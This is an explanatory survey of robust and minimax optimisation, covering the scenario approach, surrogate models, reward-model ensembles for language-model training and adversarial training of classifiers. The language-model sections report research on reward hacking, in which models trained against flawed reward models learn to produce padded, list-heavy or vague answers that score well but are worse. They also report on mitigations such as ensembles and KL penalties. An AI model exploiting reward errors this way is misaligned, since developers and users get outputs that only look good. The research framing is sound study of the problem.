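Warm starting and early stopping can shorten the inner searches. *Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation* (2026) treats minimax problems as a special case of bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another. It reports that an earlier minimax algorithm, WRA-CMA-ES, reduces computation by using both methods. A warm start begins the search from disturbances that were already damaging to similar designs. Early stopping makes sense because an evolutionary algorithm often needs only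 the order of the candidates, which may become clear well before their exact worst-case losses do.

Another shortcut uses Danskin's theorem. If a design $x$ has a single worst disturbance $d^*$, then under suitable smoothness conditions the slope of its worst-case loss equals the slope of $f(x,d^*)$ with $d^*$ held fixed. The optimiser can therefore find $d^*$ once for the current design, instead of searching again for every direction it tries. *On the Application of Danskin's Theorem to Derivative-Free Minimax Optimization* (2018) applies this to evolution strategies, which use random changes to the design to estimate which way to move it.

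Coevolution replaces the inner search with a population of disturbances that evolves alongside the population of designs. In one algorithm the same paper describes, a new design that does well against the current disturbances replaces the worst design, and a new disturbance that does more damage replaces the least damaging one. Each evaluation helps score both a design and a disturbance.

However, the populations can cycle instead of converging. Suppose the loss is $(x-d)^2$ and $d$ lies between −1 and 1. If the disturbances gather at 1, the designs move towards 1. The most damaging disturbance is then −1, so the disturbances move there and the designs follow. The minimax design is $x=0$, with a worst loss of 1, but designs that follow the latest disturbances may never settle there.

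An algorithm can prevent this by remembering past disturbances. Kania (2022), in *Single- and Multi-Objective Feasibility Robust Optimization Under Interval Uncertainty with Surrogate Modeling*, uses an iterative search of this kind, which alternates between two steps:

1. Find the best design against a short list of disturbances.
2. Search for the disturbance that is worst for that design, and add it to the list.

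In the example, a list containing only $d=1$ gives the design $x=1$. The worst disturbance for that design is $d=-1$, which gives a loss of 4. Adding $d=-1$ to the list changes the best design to $x=0$, with a worst loss of 1. No other disturbance gives a larger loss for this design, so the search stops after two rounds.

The method also limits how much the current design's worst-case loss could still be reduced. The lowest worst-case loss against the list is a lower bound on the true minimax loss, because the list omits some disturbances, and the current design's worst-case loss over all disturbances is an upper bound. Here the bounds are 0 and 4 after one round, and both are 1 after two. They are valid only if the searches find the true optima. Kania reports that iterative methods need fewer evaluations than other worst-case searches. Checking a fixed grid of disturbances is simpler, but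 Kania warns that the design may violate a constraint between the grid points.

Sessa and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for a mixture of designs, and they let the opponent mix disturbances too. The opponent puts more weight on disturbances under which earlier designs did badly, and the algorithm chooses the design that does best against the whole mixture. It then runs a real test of that design under the disturbance whose effect on it is most uncertain. They prove a bound on the number of tests needed to come within a chosen error of the best mixture. Halving the error requires at least about four times as many tests.

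### The scenario approach

A designer who can't search for the worst disturbance can still obtain a guarantee from random ones. The scenario approach draws $N$ disturbances, called scenarios, and solves

$$\min_{x,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,d_i)\le t\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N.$$

The result is the design whose worst loss over the sample, $t$, is lowest. Its true worst case may be higher, but the theory bounds the violation probability, which is the probability that a new disturbance causes a loss above $t$.

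The argument depends on support scenarios, which are those whose removal would change the solution. In a convex problem with $n$ decision variables, there are never more than $n$ of them. Now draw $N+1$ scenarios, set one aside at random and solve the problem with the rest. The solution can fail in the missing scenario only if that scenario is a support scenario of the full set. At most $n$ of the $N+1$ are, so the average violation probability is at most

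$$\frac{n}{N+1}.$$

An average could still conceal some very unlucky samples. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that the chance of drawing a sample whose solution has a violation probability above $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses a bound of this type to choose the number of scenarios for a controller. For $\varepsilon=5\%$, the numbers needed are:

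| Design variables | $n$, including $t$ | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the design is already fixed) | 1 | 90 | 270 |
| 1 | 2 | 130 | 326 |
| 10 | 11 | about 400 | about 680 |

Higher confidence requires few extra scenarios, but reducing the violation probability $\varepsilon$ to 0.5% multiplies all these numbers by about ten. The number of uncertain quantities doesn't appear in the formula, so a design with a thousand uncertain loads needs no more scenarios than a design with one.

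The guarantee does not require the designer to know the distribution, but the scenarios must come from the conditions the design will face. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) says that a solution that withstands enough random samples probably withstands the entire uncertainty set. This slightly overstates the result, which covers most of the probability but does not limit the losses in the remainder. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) notes that a finite number of scenarios can never guarantee that a constraint always holds. Because the approach controls a quantile of the loss, it suits a factory that can tolerate one bad batch in a hundred better than it suits a dam, where even a rare failure could be disastrous.

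Many design problems aren't convex, and *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) notes that the designer then can't calculate in advance how many scenarios will be enough. However, *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) shows that the proof uses convexity only to limit the number of support scenarios, so the guarantee still holds if the designer can find another limit and the problem meets the theory's other conditions. When the designer can't find another limit, the controller-tuning paper solves the problem and then calculates a bound from the solution.

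### One model for designs and disturbances

When each evaluation is a simulation that takes hours, even 400 scenarios per problem may be too many. Recent methods therefore fit a surrogate to the few simulations they can run. Older "bi-level" surrogate methods fit a separate model of the disturbances for each candidate design, without using the results from simulations of neighbouring designs.

*Efficient Robust Optimization via an Adaptive Mono-Level Gaussian Process Surrogate* fits one model over designs and disturbances together. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the loss for every combination and also indicates how uncertain each prediction is. The aim is to minimise the 95% quantile of the loss, and the method works as follows:

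1. Run about ten simulations per input, spread over the designs and disturbances.
2. Draw many possible loss surfaces that fit the results, and calculate each design's quantile on every surface. The spread of these values shows how uncertain the estimate is.
3. Choose the design with the largest expected improvement on the best quantile so far.
4. Run a few more simulations for that design, mostly where the model can't tell whether the loss is above or below the quantile. Then refit the model and return to step 2.

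The method does not need accurate estimates for poor designs. On three test functions, it needed 70 to 77% fewer simulations than a bi-level method to locate the best design with the same accuracy. For the bracket with a varying load from the first section, it used about 300 simulations, and the resulting quantile was within 0.7% of the reference solution from a brute-force search, which used about 100,000.

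The same simulations can also help optimise a second criterion. After optimising the quantile, the paper reused many of the results to minimise a weighted sum of mean and standard deviation. With equal weights, the second search needed only 10 to 20% as many new simulations as a search from scratch, because the best designs under the two criteria were close together. The reduction was smaller and less consistent for some other weights.

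The method is less reliable when the disturbances interact strongly. On the hardest test function, five of ten runs got stuck in a local minimum, though more initial simulations improved the results. The tests had at most nine inputs, and according to the paper, bi-level methods will probably become more competitive for larger, more complicated problems.

A surrogate can do even better if it uses the structure of the simulator. In *BONSAI*, Kudva and Paulson (2025) consider systems made of connected parts, such as a chemical plant whose reactor feeds a separator. Their method fits a separate Gaussian process to each unknown part and uses known formulas for the rest. To look for the worst case, it evaluates the combined model under many disturbances, which takes little computation compared with running the simulator.

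Tests compared BONSAI with five other methods on eight problems, including a heat-exchanger network and a vibration absorber. Each method had 100 evaluations per run and 30 runs per problem. BONSAI found the designs with the best average worst-case performance on every problem. Methods that optimised for nominal conditions improved quickly and then levelled off far from the robust optimum. Even with randomly chosen simulations, BONSAI's structured model produced better designs than all the competing methods, so much of the gain came from the model. BONSAI requires a simulator that outputs its intermediate results, which commercial software may not provide.

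### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose that 100 designs all have a true mean loss of 5, and that each estimate is unbiased, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average. An optimiser that picks the design with the lowest estimate will therefore underestimate its loss by about half, because it selects for large negative errors.

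If the designs really do differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. Let their true scores be normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors with standard deviation $s$. The share of the winner's apparent advantage over the average design that comes from luck is, on average,

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

When $s=\tau$, this is one half. As the search converges, the remaining candidates become more alike, so $\tau$ shrinks and chance affects the ranking more unless the optimiser runs more tests.

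The bias from selecting the design with the best estimate is larger for criteria that are harder to estimate. If 100 designs have equal variances and the optimiser tests each five times, the lowest sample variance is typically about 6% of the true variance. A sampled worst case is already too low, and selecting the design with the lowest one adds to the underestimate. Selection is also why the scenario approach needs about 400 scenarios to choose a design with ten variables, but only 90 to check a fixed one.

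An algorithm that always keeps its best candidate can preserve a lucky estimate for the rest of the search. Rakshit and colleagues describe how a poor candidate with a misleadingly good result can survive into the next generation while a better one drops out. One remedy they report is to add a multiple of the standard error to each estimated loss, so that a candidate can't win easily on a few good tests. The multiple starts small to let the search explore, and grows later. Jin and Branke describe another remedy, which is to accept a new candidate only if it beats its parent by a set margin.

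To find out how good the winner is, the designer has to test it again with fresh disturbances. Reusing the old ones would repeat the luck that helped it win. The average loss in the new tests is an unbiased estimate of the winner's mean loss because those tests played no part in choosing it. If the designer uses them to choose among ten finalists, the estimate is biased again, though less so, and an unbiased estimate for the final choice requires a third set of tests.

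Fresh random tests help less with a worst case, since they can miss the same rare disturbance that the search missed. The designer should instead search longer for damaging disturbances, from new starting points, on the few remaining designs.

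## Mean, minimum and variance-penalised rewards in language-model training

Picking the design with the best estimated performance favours designs whose performance is overestimated. Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale. They want a model whose answers people like, but they can't ask people about every answer it gives during training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences. They then optimise the language model against the reward model's predictions.

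Human raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers then fit a reward $r(y)$ for each answer $y$, so that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

Because higher rewards are better, the worst case is the lowest reward, and a variance penalty is subtracted from the mean instead of added.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, usually by maximising

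$$\mathrm{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-b\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the new model, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $D$ is relative entropy, usually called the KL divergence in this field. The coefficient $b$ discourages large changes.

Both methods can exploit errors in the reward model, because they favour answers with high rewards and some of those rewards are too high. Typically the answers improve at first, but with further optimisation their true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

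These errors do more harm when $b$ is small. The optimal $\pi$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/b}$, the same exponential weighting that the opponent uses in entropic risk. Suppose two answers are equally good but the reward model overrates one of them by 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the overrated answer against the other by $e^{1/b}$, which is about 2.7 at $b=1$, 148 at $b=0.2$ and 22,000 at $b=0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the quality lost through reward errors, which enter the formula through this exponential.

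### Three rules for an ensemble

Developers cannot tell from a single reward model which of its rewards are wrong. They can instead train several on the same data with different random seeds and see where their rewards differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues were the first to directly compare three ways to combine the rewards of such an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a weight times the variance.

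Suppose five reward models score three answers as follows, and the variance has a weight of 0.5:

| Answer | Five rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.6 | 4 | 4.48 | 4.5 |
| Fluke | 13, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Padded | 8, 8, 7, 8, 8 | 7.8 | 7 | 7.72 | 2 |

The mean ranks the fluke above the sound answer because one model scores the fluke far too high. The minimum and the penalised mean both rank the sound answer above the fluke. All three rules rank the padded answer highest because every model makes the same error of scoring it too high.

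The variance penalty isn't monotone here either. If all five models gave the fluke a reward of 3, its penalised score would be 3, and raising one of those rewards to 13 would lower the score to −3. This drop is easier to defend for an ensemble than for a design, because the five rewards estimate one quantity. Large disagreement among them suggests that the answer is unlike anything in the training data, which would make the four rewards of 3 less trustworthy too.

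The minimum and the variance, unlike the mean, also require the reward models' scores for each prompt to share a common baseline. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model fits the data equally well if a constant is added to all its scores for that prompt. Different constants in different models don't affect how the mean ranks the answers, but they can change which model has the lowest reward and how much the models appear to disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

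### Coste and colleagues' experiment

Measuring overoptimisation requires a standard of true quality, but human ratings of millions of answers would be too expensive. Coste and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, following a set-up that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had introduced. The gold model labelled the preferences used to train the much smaller reward models, and it also judged the final results.

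The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. Coste and colleagues trained the reward models on pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Human raters often disagree on about a quarter of such pairs, so they ran the experiment both with correct labels and with 25% of the labels reversed.

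The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With 44-million-parameter reward models and correct labels, the mean, minimum and penalised mean all scored about 30% higher with the gold model than single reward models did on average. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, and of the three, only the mean overoptimised.

In reinforcement learning, optimising the minimum or the variance-penalised mean reward reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of $b=0.01$, prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient 20 times as large, and the final score was significantly lower.

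Disagreement within the ensemble helps to explain the difference. When the language model maximised the mean reward under noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training. With a variance weight of 0.1, it grew by about 20%. Without the penalty, training had evidently moved the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated, and the penalty lowered the reward for these answers.

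### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained language models five times each. Two tasks used human preferences, one about summaries of online posts and the other about an assistant's replies. A third rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source text.

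The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining had the same top answer more often, and each also scored the others' top answers too high. An ensemble of separately pretrained models therefore worked better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like the ensemble in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

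Even reward models that were pretrained separately shared many errors. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble's mean reward, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries of posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer facts that could be wrong.

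Choosing among the three rules can't correct an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates an answer by $e$, the mean and the minimum both rise by $e$ and the variance doesn't change, so all three scores rise by $e$.

Adding members to an ensemble helps less when their errors are partly shared, just as diversifying a portfolio helps less when its assets are correlated. If the members' errors are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance of the error to 60% of one member's, and no number of members can reduce it below 50%. Coste and colleagues found that four members usually did about as well as five.

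Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a general version of this result for the mean. As an ensemble of $n$ reward models grows, training against it converges to training against the average reward model, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The limit is the best model for the true reward if the members are right on average, or for the biased reward if they share a bias. The proof concerns ideal training, and the paper has no experiments on ensembles.

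### When each rule does better

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the rules, but subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. Their ensembles had separately pretrained members, and they used each rule to select one answer from 64 summaries or 32 replies. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the starting model.

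| Rule | Summaries, 220M reward models | Summaries, 3B reward models | Assistant, 3B reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |

The cautious rules do slightly better than the mean on summaries when the reward models are small, but the mean does best in both columns when they are large. For summaries, using an ensemble at all makes more difference than the choice of rule.

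This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, whose conditions were different. A search through 12,500 answers will find rarer errors than a search through 64. Random label errors also affect each small reward model differently, and the minimum and the variance are good at detecting errors that the models don't share. The strength of the optimisation is probably not the whole explanation, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than their best-of-$n$ selection did, and the rules still performed alike. At the lowest KL penalty, with 3B reward models, the judge's average reward for the assistant was 2.65 with the mean and 2.69 with the standard-deviation penalty, compared with 2.25 for a single model.

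The evidence therefore favours a cautious rule when the reward models are small or their labels are noisy, and the mean when the models are accurate. None of the rules makes it safe to optimise strongly against a poor ensemble. With the 220M reward models, lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the judge's reward for summaries from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean, from −0.33 to −0.96 with the standard-deviation penalty, and from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model.

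Hahami and colleagues, whose entropic formula gives all three rules as special cases or approximations, suggest setting the weight on the variance to $1/(2b)$ so that developers don't have to tune it. At $b=0.01$ the weight is 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 in one of their reinforcement-learning runs. A weight of 50 would also rely heavily on the measured variance, which is typically off by about 71% with five members. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a freely tuned weight may be making up for badly calibrated reward models.

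### What a reward-model judge can't show

Let $g(y)$ be the gold model's reward for an answer and $h(y)$ the reward that people would give it. The error of a smaller reward model is

$$r-h=(r-g)+(g-h).$$

Coste and colleagues' experiment measures only $r-g$. If the gold model overrates long answers, the smaller models learn this bias from its labels, the language model learns to write long answers, and its score from the gold model rises. When Coste and colleagues report that a rule practically eliminated overoptimisation, they mean overoptimisation as measured by the gold model.

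Using human labels doesn't solve the problem if the judge learns from the same labels as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so they checked some results by asking PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those data, which of two answers was better. After reinforcement learning, PaLM-2's comparisons revealed more reward hacking than the trained judge did. The researchers' counts of lists, words and copied passages are also useful because they don't depend on any model's judgement.

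A reward-model judge can still compare rules fairly on errors that it doesn't share with the ensemble. It also allows experiments too large for people to rate by hand, such as one with 12.5 million answers.

### More varied ensembles and familiar answers

Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources ensembles need and to make their members more varied. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same underlying model for all members and train only a small set of extra parameters for each, often less than 1% of the total. Members trained this way were too similar for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that pushes the members' parameters in different directions, and then penalise the standard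 deviation of their rewards.

Making ensemble members differ doesn't guarantee that they will disagree where they are wrong. Rather than measuring disagreement, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, check whether an answer resembles the reward model's training data. They train a model to predict each next word, or part of a word, in those data. If an answer includes a word that this model rules out at that point, the method gives that choice the lowest possible value. Other choices keep their ordinary values, so penalising unfamiliar answers doesn't distort the comparison of familiar ones.

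The measurements behind this idea are quite persuasive. For answers containing only words that the data supported, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs. For other answers it agreed on 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These other answers became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues report that their method prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives they tested, though they again measured this with a gold model.

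This approach can catch a mistake that all the members of an ensemble would share if the mistake involves unfamiliar text, but it misses biases in the training data, such as raters' preference for padded answers. It also excludes good answers that are unfamiliar. Because a trained model usually gives every word at least a tiny probability, someone has to choose a threshold below which probabilities count as zero, much as a designer has to cut off a normal distribution to make an uncertainty set.

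### Variation between answers

The reward models in an ensemble can give the same answer different rewards. A language model also chooses words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt, and even a perfect reward model would give those answers different rewards. A developer can apply the average, the worst case or CVaR to either kind of variation, but the two uses solve different problems. If a language model gives an excellent answer 95% of the time and a harmful one otherwise, taking the minimum over reward models doesn't help when they all score the excellent answer high and the harmful one low.

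In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues proposed training a language model to maximise the average reward over its worst answers to each prompt. This average is CVaR computed on rewards instead of losses. Before training, their method fixes the fraction of answers that count as worst. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes this fraction as an input, so it could be run more cautiously in a medical service than in a creative-writing tool.

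Their model has five sets of small adjustments to its parameters, and a small network turns the requested fraction into a mixture of the five. Training uses the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, with another network predicting the threshold $c$ for each prompt and fraction. Liu and colleagues trained with fractions of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, then tested the fractions in between. The main experiments used a language model with 70 million parameters, and the results below are for harmlessness and for writing positive film reviews:

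| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Fixed, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Fixed, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training for the worst 90% is close to ordinary training on the average. On film reviews, the model trained this way scored highest among the fixed models on the worst 80% of answers, but its worst 20% scored below the untrained model's. Training for the worst 10% reversed this trade-off. Harmlessness involved no such trade-off, because the most cautious of these fixed models was also the best on the worst 80%.

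The adjustable model did about as well as the best fixed model in each column. It used about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed model. Its small leads are weak evidence that it is better, because results varied between random seeds by about 0.2 on harmlessness and 0.2 to 0.25 on reviews.

Liu and colleagues mostly scored answers with reward or cost models. As a check, they used a separate language model, Gemma 4, to rate safety. Gemma 4 rated the adjustable model as more harmless than the best of the five fixed models in 53 to 59% of comparisons. It slightly favoured models trained separately for each tested fraction over the adjustable model. Liu and colleagues say human ratings would still be valuable because their scoring models are imperfect.

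The objective can also give little weight to rare prompts on which every answer is harmful, because it takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. A developer who worries about such prompts would have to apply CVaR across prompts too.

The two kinds of uncertainty can make each other worse. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful and have a true reward of −10, while the rest have a reward of 1. If the reward model gives the harmful answers −5 and scores the rest correctly, the estimated mean is too high by 0.25 and the estimated CVaR of the worst 5% by 5. The error is 20 times as large because CVaR multiplies the weight of the harmful answers by $1/0.05$.

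Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a related bound on the total shortfall of an agent that learns from comparisons while an adversary reverses some of the labels. The bound has one term for sampling error and another for the reversed labels. Moving from the average to the worst 5% multiplies the sampling term by about 4.5 and the label term by 20. Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons in areas where its reward estimate is poor. They assume a linear reward, so these factors may not carry over to large language models.

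### Seeking the best answers

Developers sometimes want more variation among a model's attempts. In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so a language model can try a problem many times and needs to succeed only once. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to concentrate the model on a few approaches that already work, which raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but can lower the chance that at least one of many attempts does.

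Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for each problem with

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathrm{E}\big[e^{\theta r}\big],\qquad\theta>0.$$

This is the entropic-risk formula with $\theta=1/b$, but since $r$ is a reward, a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to the best results instead of the worst.

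If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the objective is $\frac1\theta\log(1+p(e^\theta-1))$. For a single problem, this rises with $p$, as the average reward does, but the two objectives weight problems differently during training. At $\theta=2$, a small increase in $p$ raises this objective about four times as much on a problem with $p=0.1$ as on one with $p=0.9$, whereas it raises the average equally on both.

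In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, Jiang and colleagues started the learner near an action worth 0.6, although another was worth 1. The learner stayed at 0.6 when it maximised the average reward, but reached the better action when $\theta$ was 4 or more. They also prove that increasing $\theta$ beyond a certain point slows learning.

They then trained five language models on mathematics problems. The table gives average success rates on six benchmarks for three of these models, with one attempt and with 32:

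| Model | Before training | Average reward | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

Risk-seeking training did better than average-reward training with 32 attempts in every case, and about as well or better with one attempt. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two methods that directly optimise success over many attempts did better still with 32 attempts, at 51.0% and 49.8%. With one attempt, they did slightly worse than average-reward training.

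Risk-seeking training did not always expand what a model could do. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on the average reward lowered the 32-attempt success rate from 27.9% to 21.0%. Risk-seeking training recovered part of the loss. With very many attempts, however, the untrained model was still at least as good, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best solutions were too far from what these models did at the start.

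These gains depend on a reward that is almost always right. Hahami and colleagues note that the same formula, applied to disagreement between reward models, raises the score of an answer whose reward is uncertain. At $\theta=1$, the fluke from the earlier table scores 11.4 and the sound answer 4.7. The benefit of 32 attempts also requires a person or program that can recognise the correct one. For an essay or medical advice, another reward model would usually choose the best of the 32, which would again favour answers that it overrates.

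## Average against worst-case accuracy in trained classifiers

The language-model experiments usually relied on another model to judge quality. Image classification has a firmer standard because every test image has a label, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on ordinary images when they train it for worse conditions. They have done this most thoroughly for tiny changes to an image and for rare groups of images. In both cases the design is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and $x$ is an image with label $y$. Accuracies are percentages.

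### Adversarial training

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le r}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $|\delta|$ is the largest change to any pixel. The criterion takes the worst case over changes but the average over images. A common limit is $r=8/255$, or about 3% of a pixel's full range.

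*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this minimax problem the basis of a training method. The exact worst change is too hard to find, so the method searches for a damaging one:

1. Add a small random change to the image.
2. Calculate which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, and move every pixel a small step that way.
3. Bring any pixel that has moved too far back to the limit, and repeat step 2, typically ten times in all.
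4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the changed image.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

### A conflict that more data can't remove

Early adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unchanged images than normally trained ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an example in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

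With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that uses the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, whose value is $1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

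No classifier can do very well on both tests because of inputs whose strong feature points to one class and whose weak features point to the other. These inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, where the weak features are right, and 95% of the data under attack, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, because the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class. Each percentage point of standard accuracy it gives up on these inputs can therefore gain at most 19 points under attack. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

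More data doesn't remove the trade-off between average and worst-case accuracy, because the argument applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. In experiments with real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy with the full datasets but could raise it when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits.

### The reply from real images

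In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image classes don't overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack can change a pixel by only 0.031. The classes in three other image collections were also more than twice the attack limit apart, after Yang and colleagues set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

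If different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, an image that moves by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that chooses the nearest class is therefore right on every image, with or without such a change. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to such data, because it requires classes that overlap.

But separation within a sample is weak evidence. If we drew 50,000 inputs from the example above, the two closest inputs with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the attacker's limit. With thousands of features, almost any two inputs differ a lot in at least one of them. The sample would therefore pass Yang and colleagues' test, even though the conflict is built into the distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on finite datasets don't prove that the underlying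 classes are separate.

A robust classifier may also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learning algorithm can reach 100% standard accuracy on all of them, but the robust accuracy of any algorithm averages less than 51% across the family.

Yang and colleagues' training results are more persuasive. An adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the test images. The network could therefore be accurate both with and without attacks on images it had seen, but it generalised badly to new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, often improved both standard test accuracy and test accuracy under attack. On photographs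 of house numbers, it raised these from 91.9% to 94.1% and from 54.4% to 62.4% for one robust method. At least part of the earlier loss of accuracy therefore came from the training method.

### The weight in TRADES

The method in that last comparison was TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed to make the trade-off adjustable. A classifier can fail under attack because it already misclassifies the unchanged image, or because it classifies the image correctly but a small change tips it into another class. The total error under attack is the sum of these two errors. TRADES puts a weight $w$ on a term that represents the second:

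$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+w\max_{|\delta|\le r}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares the network's prediction $f_\theta(x)$ with the label. The second compares its predictions for the original and changed images, so it can also use unlabelled images.

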